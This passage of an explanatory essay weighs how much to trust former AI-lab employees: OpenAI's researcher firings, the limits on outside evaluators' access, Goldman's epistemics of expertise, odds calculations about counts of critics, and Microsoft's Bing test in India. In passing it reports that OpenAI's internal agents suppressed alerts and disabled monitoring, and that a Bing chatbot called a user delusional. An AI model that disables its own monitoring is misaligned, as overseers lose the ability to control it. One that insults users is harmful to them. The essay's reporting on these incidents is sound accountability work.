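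Whistleblower law would probably help the researchers only a little. SB 53 does not cover warnings to a nonprofit evaluator. If the researchers claimed that OpenAI had punished them for warnings inside the company, they would need reasonable cause to think that hidden reasoning posed a catastrophic danger. OpenAI would then have to defend the firings in court, which might reveal what the investigation found.

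### After the dismissals

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29 about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Constantin reports that they gave the company until November 13 to answer. No reply had become public by early December.

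OpenAI's own disclosures have supported the researchers' concern about monitoring. In October the company disclosed that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The following month it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, cited both in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack on November 16, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major lab had identified. None of this shows why the company fired the three, though it makes their advice look better.

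On the same day, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it did not. However, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes much narrower terms than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised evaluators in September. The assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack. Apollo's staff may freely discuss the work only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and if anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee would therefore have no safe way to warn Apollo privately.

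OpenAI says that the industry has no standard for such arrangements yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The assessors have also gained some protection. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

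METR proposed a broad survey and asked to examine internal incidents like the Hugging Face attack, but its first assessment covers only a single large training run. Transluce has six weeks, with a longer visit planned for early 2027. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. The three former researchers regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise, and they are clearly right about access.

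Apollo's team of six will spend four months at the company and then publish two reports. It has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess, so outsiders should learn in 2027 how much the restrictions mattered.

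## How much an insider's word should count

Apollo's assessors will not report on OpenAI until 2027. Until outsiders can check more for themselves, they have to judge many claims about the labs by how much they trust the person making them. Former employees report facts they observed, relay what colleagues said, judge a company's culture and make forecasts. Having worked at a lab helps much more with some of these than with others.

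| Kind of claim | Example | What working at the lab adds | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed fact | Mira Murati on what Sam Altman told her about a safety review | A great deal; often nobody else could supply it | It stays true but becomes less relevant |
| What colleagues say | Jacob Coxon on how much Anthropic's executives fear AI | A lot, though the speaker's friends may not be typical | Within months, if people leave or change their minds |
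| Judgement of culture | Rosie Campbell on OpenAI's turn towards products | Something, though outsiders can also see what a company launches | Over a year or two, as managers and staff change |
| Forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo on when AGI will arrive | Little, apart from early sight of unreleased models | Quickly, but in the end anyone can check it |

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He compared the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Readers can judge a former employee's report of an observed fact in much the same way, by asking what job the person had and who else was present.

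That approach doesn't work for forecasts, because nobody has seen the future. Roose (2024) reported that Kokotajlo expected AGI around 2050 before he joined OpenAI in 2022, but by 2024 thought there was a 50% chance it would arrive by 2027. He changed his mind after seeing how quickly AI was improving, but the public soon saw most of the same improvement. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model, so its staff were about seven months ahead of the public. An insider's head start on forecasts lasts roughly as long as a lab keeps its models private. That head start may have grown by late 2026, when labs were holding back some models they considered too dangerous to release.

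Inside knowledge also stops growing on the day someone leaves. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while a stranger describes the passing traffic. It is reasonable to believe the stranger until you open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded. Former employees are in a position similar to the stranger's when they describe events after their departure, as William Saunders is with OpenAI's security since February 2024.

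Goldman thinks a novice's best evidence may be an expert's track record. Few people in 2001 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day could check by looking up. Kokotajlo has made his forecasts unusually easy to check. But readers know about his 2021 scenario largely because it did well. Plenty of other people wrote about the future of AI that year, and hardly anyone rereads the forecasts that turned out wrong.

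### What research on corporate fraud adds

Economists have better data on insiders who expose corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) covers the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and records who exposed each one. Employees exposed 19% of them, ahead of industry regulators (16%), the media (14%), auditors (14%) and the SEC (6%). People whose job was to look for fraud found 35% of the cases before Congress tightened the rules with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and slightly more than half afterwards.

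Employees exposed more frauds than short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. The blog post *paradox of whistle blowing* (hicksian, 2008) quotes the economists' explanation that employees have weak incentives to speak but the best access to information. Short sellers have strong incentives but know less.

Legal rewards for exposing fraud against the government affected detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits, which is encouraging for New York City's idea of paying AI whistleblowers. In a later version of the paper, Dyck and colleagues added that money helps explain why employees come forward, while reputation matters little except to journalists on large cases. Reputation may matter more to AI critics, since Coxon became famous overnight.

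The 19% figure is the share of exposed frauds that employees brought to light, not the share of employees' complaints that were true. Someone judging a particular critic needs to know how often such critics raise false alarms, which a study of exposed frauds can't show.

### What the number of critics proves

The public hears mostly from the former employees who complain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people leave a lab, and that 1% of them criticise it in public if it is careful and 3% if it is careless. Even a careful lab has some critics, because in any large group a few people will be unhappy or mistaken. On average the careful lab gets ten critics and the careless one thirty.

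The chance of at least one critic is above 99.99% at either lab. Headlines usually report only that a former employee has accused a lab of recklessness, and that alone does almost nothing to distinguish the two.

The count is more useful. Each critic is three times as likely at the careless lab, so each one multiplies the odds that the lab is careless by 3. But each person who leaves quietly is slightly more likely at the careful lab (99% against 97%), so each multiplies the odds by about 0.98. If you start with even odds, then after k critics the odds of carelessness are

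3^k × (0.97/0.99)^(1000 − k).

Twelve critics multiply the odds against the lab being careful by 531,441, but the 988 people who left quietly divide them by about 570 million. Taken together, the 1,000 departures therefore favour the careful lab, although a newspaper that printed photographs of the twelve critics would give the opposite impression. The two effects would balance at just over 18 critics out of 1,000.

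Contracts that forbid criticism change the calculation. The last column of the table assumes that both labs use such contracts and that they silence two of every three people who would otherwise have spoken.

| Critics among 1,000 leavers | Everyone free to speak | Two in three would-be critics silenced at both labs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Careful, about 900,000 to 1 | About even |
| 12 | Careful, about 1,100 to 1 | Careless, about 700 to 1 |
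| 18 | About even | Careless, about 500,000 to 1 |
| 20 | Careless, about 7 to 1 | Careless, about 5 million to 1 |

The same twelve critics are now strong evidence for the opposite conclusion. If only the careless lab uses the contract, its rate falls from 3% to 1%, the two labs produce the same number of critics, and the count can't be used to tell them apart. The contract would then be better evidence than the number of critics. The small number of public critics among OpenAI's former staff was therefore only weak evidence in its favour before it dropped its lifetime ban on criticism in May 2024.

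The huge odds in the table depend on exact rates, which nobody knows for any real lab. The rates also vary with whom a lab hires. Roose noted that some of the OpenAI critics had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has become concerned with existential threats from AI. A careful lab that recruits many worried people may produce more critics than a careless lab that recruits none. Campbell thought xAI was probably less careful than OpenAI, yet former xAI staff have been much less prominent as critics.

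The calculation also assumes that people decide separately, but former staff often act together. The names of former OpenAI employees appear 27 times across the "Right to Warn" letter, the 2025 amicus brief and the April 2025 letter to the attorneys general, but they belong to only 18 people. Lawrence Lessig, who filed the brief, had also advised the "Right to Warn" group. In the invented example, 27 critics would favour the careless lab by about 18,000 to 1, while 18 would be no evidence either way.

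Goldman worked out when a second person's agreement adds evidence. Suppose a former employee would call a lab careless 80% of the time if it were careless and 20% of the time if it were not. The complaint then multiplies the odds of carelessness by 4. If a friend would repeat the complaint 40% of the time whether or not it was true, the repetition adds nothing, because the two 40% chances cancel in the ratio. If the friend looks into it first, and would agree 60% of the time when the complaint is true and 20% when it is false, the friend's agreement triples the odds, to 12 times their starting value. A friend who isn't completely independent can still add evidence, as long as they are more likely to agree when the complaint is true.

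Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. His view has some intuitive support, since choosing whom to believe can take judgement. If experienced engineers regularly repeat what one colleague says and ignore another, that is some reason to trust the first. But a reader of a list of signatures rarely knows how the signers made up their minds.

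### The Bing test in India

In June 2024 Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to review certain models before release. His claim was correct, although he had not witnessed the events himself.

There had been public signs of a test. According to Futurism, people in India were reporting problems with a Bing chatbot on Microsoft's forum by late November 2022, more than two months before its Western launch. When a user there named Gupta suggested sharing screenshots of a conversation, the chatbot replied, "You are either delusional or paranoid," according to Fortune (2023). These reports didn't show which model the chatbot used or whether anyone had reviewed it. In a 2023 policy document, Microsoft said that the board's review process dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through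 it. A reader would naturally have assumed that the review came before the public used the model.

Kokotajlo's account, as Roose reported it, was second-hand. He said others had told him that Microsoft lacked the board's approval for the tests, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of them from reports of Bing behaving strangely. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, replied that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The NZ Herald reprinted this first version of the article, with the denial unchallenged. Platformer pointed out that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it. That was a fair reading at the time, since a flat denial from the company that ran the tests normally outweighs a rumour from another company.

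Shaw then said that "after more research" Microsoft had found "a small flight", meaning a limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later. Microsoft had reversed itself by August 8, 2024, when Senator Warren's office (2024) published a letter that mentions the reversal and asks Altman to list every case in which an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols.

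Microsoft's admission settled the main point, because the company had the records and no reason to invent a breach of its own rules. It was still unclear whether the board had been negligent, because members could have given the later approval after examining the trial and finding nothing wrong, or after barely looking at it.

The New Yorker returned to the story in 2026. According to a summary of its article in the Indian newspaper Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, and Natasha McCauley, then a director, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". He had signed the "Right to Warn" letter with Kokotajlo, so the two may have drawn on the same colleagues. The summary dates Microsoft's reversal to after the New Yorker's article, but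 the senator's letter shows that this is more than a year too late. Windows Central also relays a report that Altman kept the test from the board, and adds that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the report's allegations.

Campbell described the test under oath in May 2026. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a report on her testimony, quotes her as saying that this model had not posed a huge risk but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Her sworn testimony added little evidence that the test took place, since Microsoft had admitted it two years earlier. She mainly explained why skipping a review might matter even when no harm results.

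The jury also heard a separate accusation, that Altman falsely said another model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the board's review. Murati's deposition appears to support this, but nobody has admitted to it, whereas Microsoft admitted to the trial in India. Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that the accusation was true, according to Piedmont Exedra. Schizer, who charged $1,500 an hour, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is an opinion about how boards should behave, not evidence that Altman misled anyone.

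### Signs of credibility

Kokotajlo told Roose that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, and few people would risk that much to say something they did not believe. That is evidence of his sincerity, but he could still have been wrong about India if his colleagues had misinformed him.

Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may prefer to fund studies of promising drugs. Lab staff who hold shares in their employer have a similar reason to think well of it, so those who criticise it are speaking against their financial interest. Coxon's OpenAI shares give him little reason to exaggerate OpenAI's failings, though they might give him a reason to exaggerate Anthropic's failings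 or the power of AI in general.

An oath deters lies through the threat of prosecution, but it doesn't deter mistakes, because perjury means knowingly saying something false. Cross-examination is often a better check, as Campbell's concession about xAI shows.

Specific claims are easier to check. Kokotajlo named a country, a product and a review board, so Microsoft could search its records and confirm that he was right. A charge that a company has a reckless culture can't be checked this way. But specific claims can still be false, and Microsoft's first denial was as specific as Kokotajlo's claim. Goldman suggests that a novice can look at which side keeps rebutting the other's points. That test would have favored Microsoft until it checked its records.

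Two accounts corroborate each other only if they have different sources. McCauley's and Ilya Sutskever's accounts of Altman overlapped, but Microsoft's records did not depend on talk among OpenAI staff.

Microsoft's reversal is the clearest example of an admission against interest, because it embarrassed the company. Statements by lab staff about extinction are harder to classify. Timnit Gebru thinks they advertise the product, in which case they are not against the labs' interest. It is less clear how Anthropic gains from Evan Hubinger's admission that it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also quotes.

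### Questions to ask about a former employee's claim

- Did the speaker see this, hear it from a colleague, or infer it?
- When did the speaker leave, and what has the company changed since?
- If several people say the same thing, how many of them found it out for themselves?
- What do they stand to gain or lose, in money or reputation, if people believe them?
- Which records would show that the claim is false, and has the company looked at them?
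- How many others left without complaining, and were they free to complain?
- If it is a forecast, would it be any less convincing from someone who had never worked at a lab?
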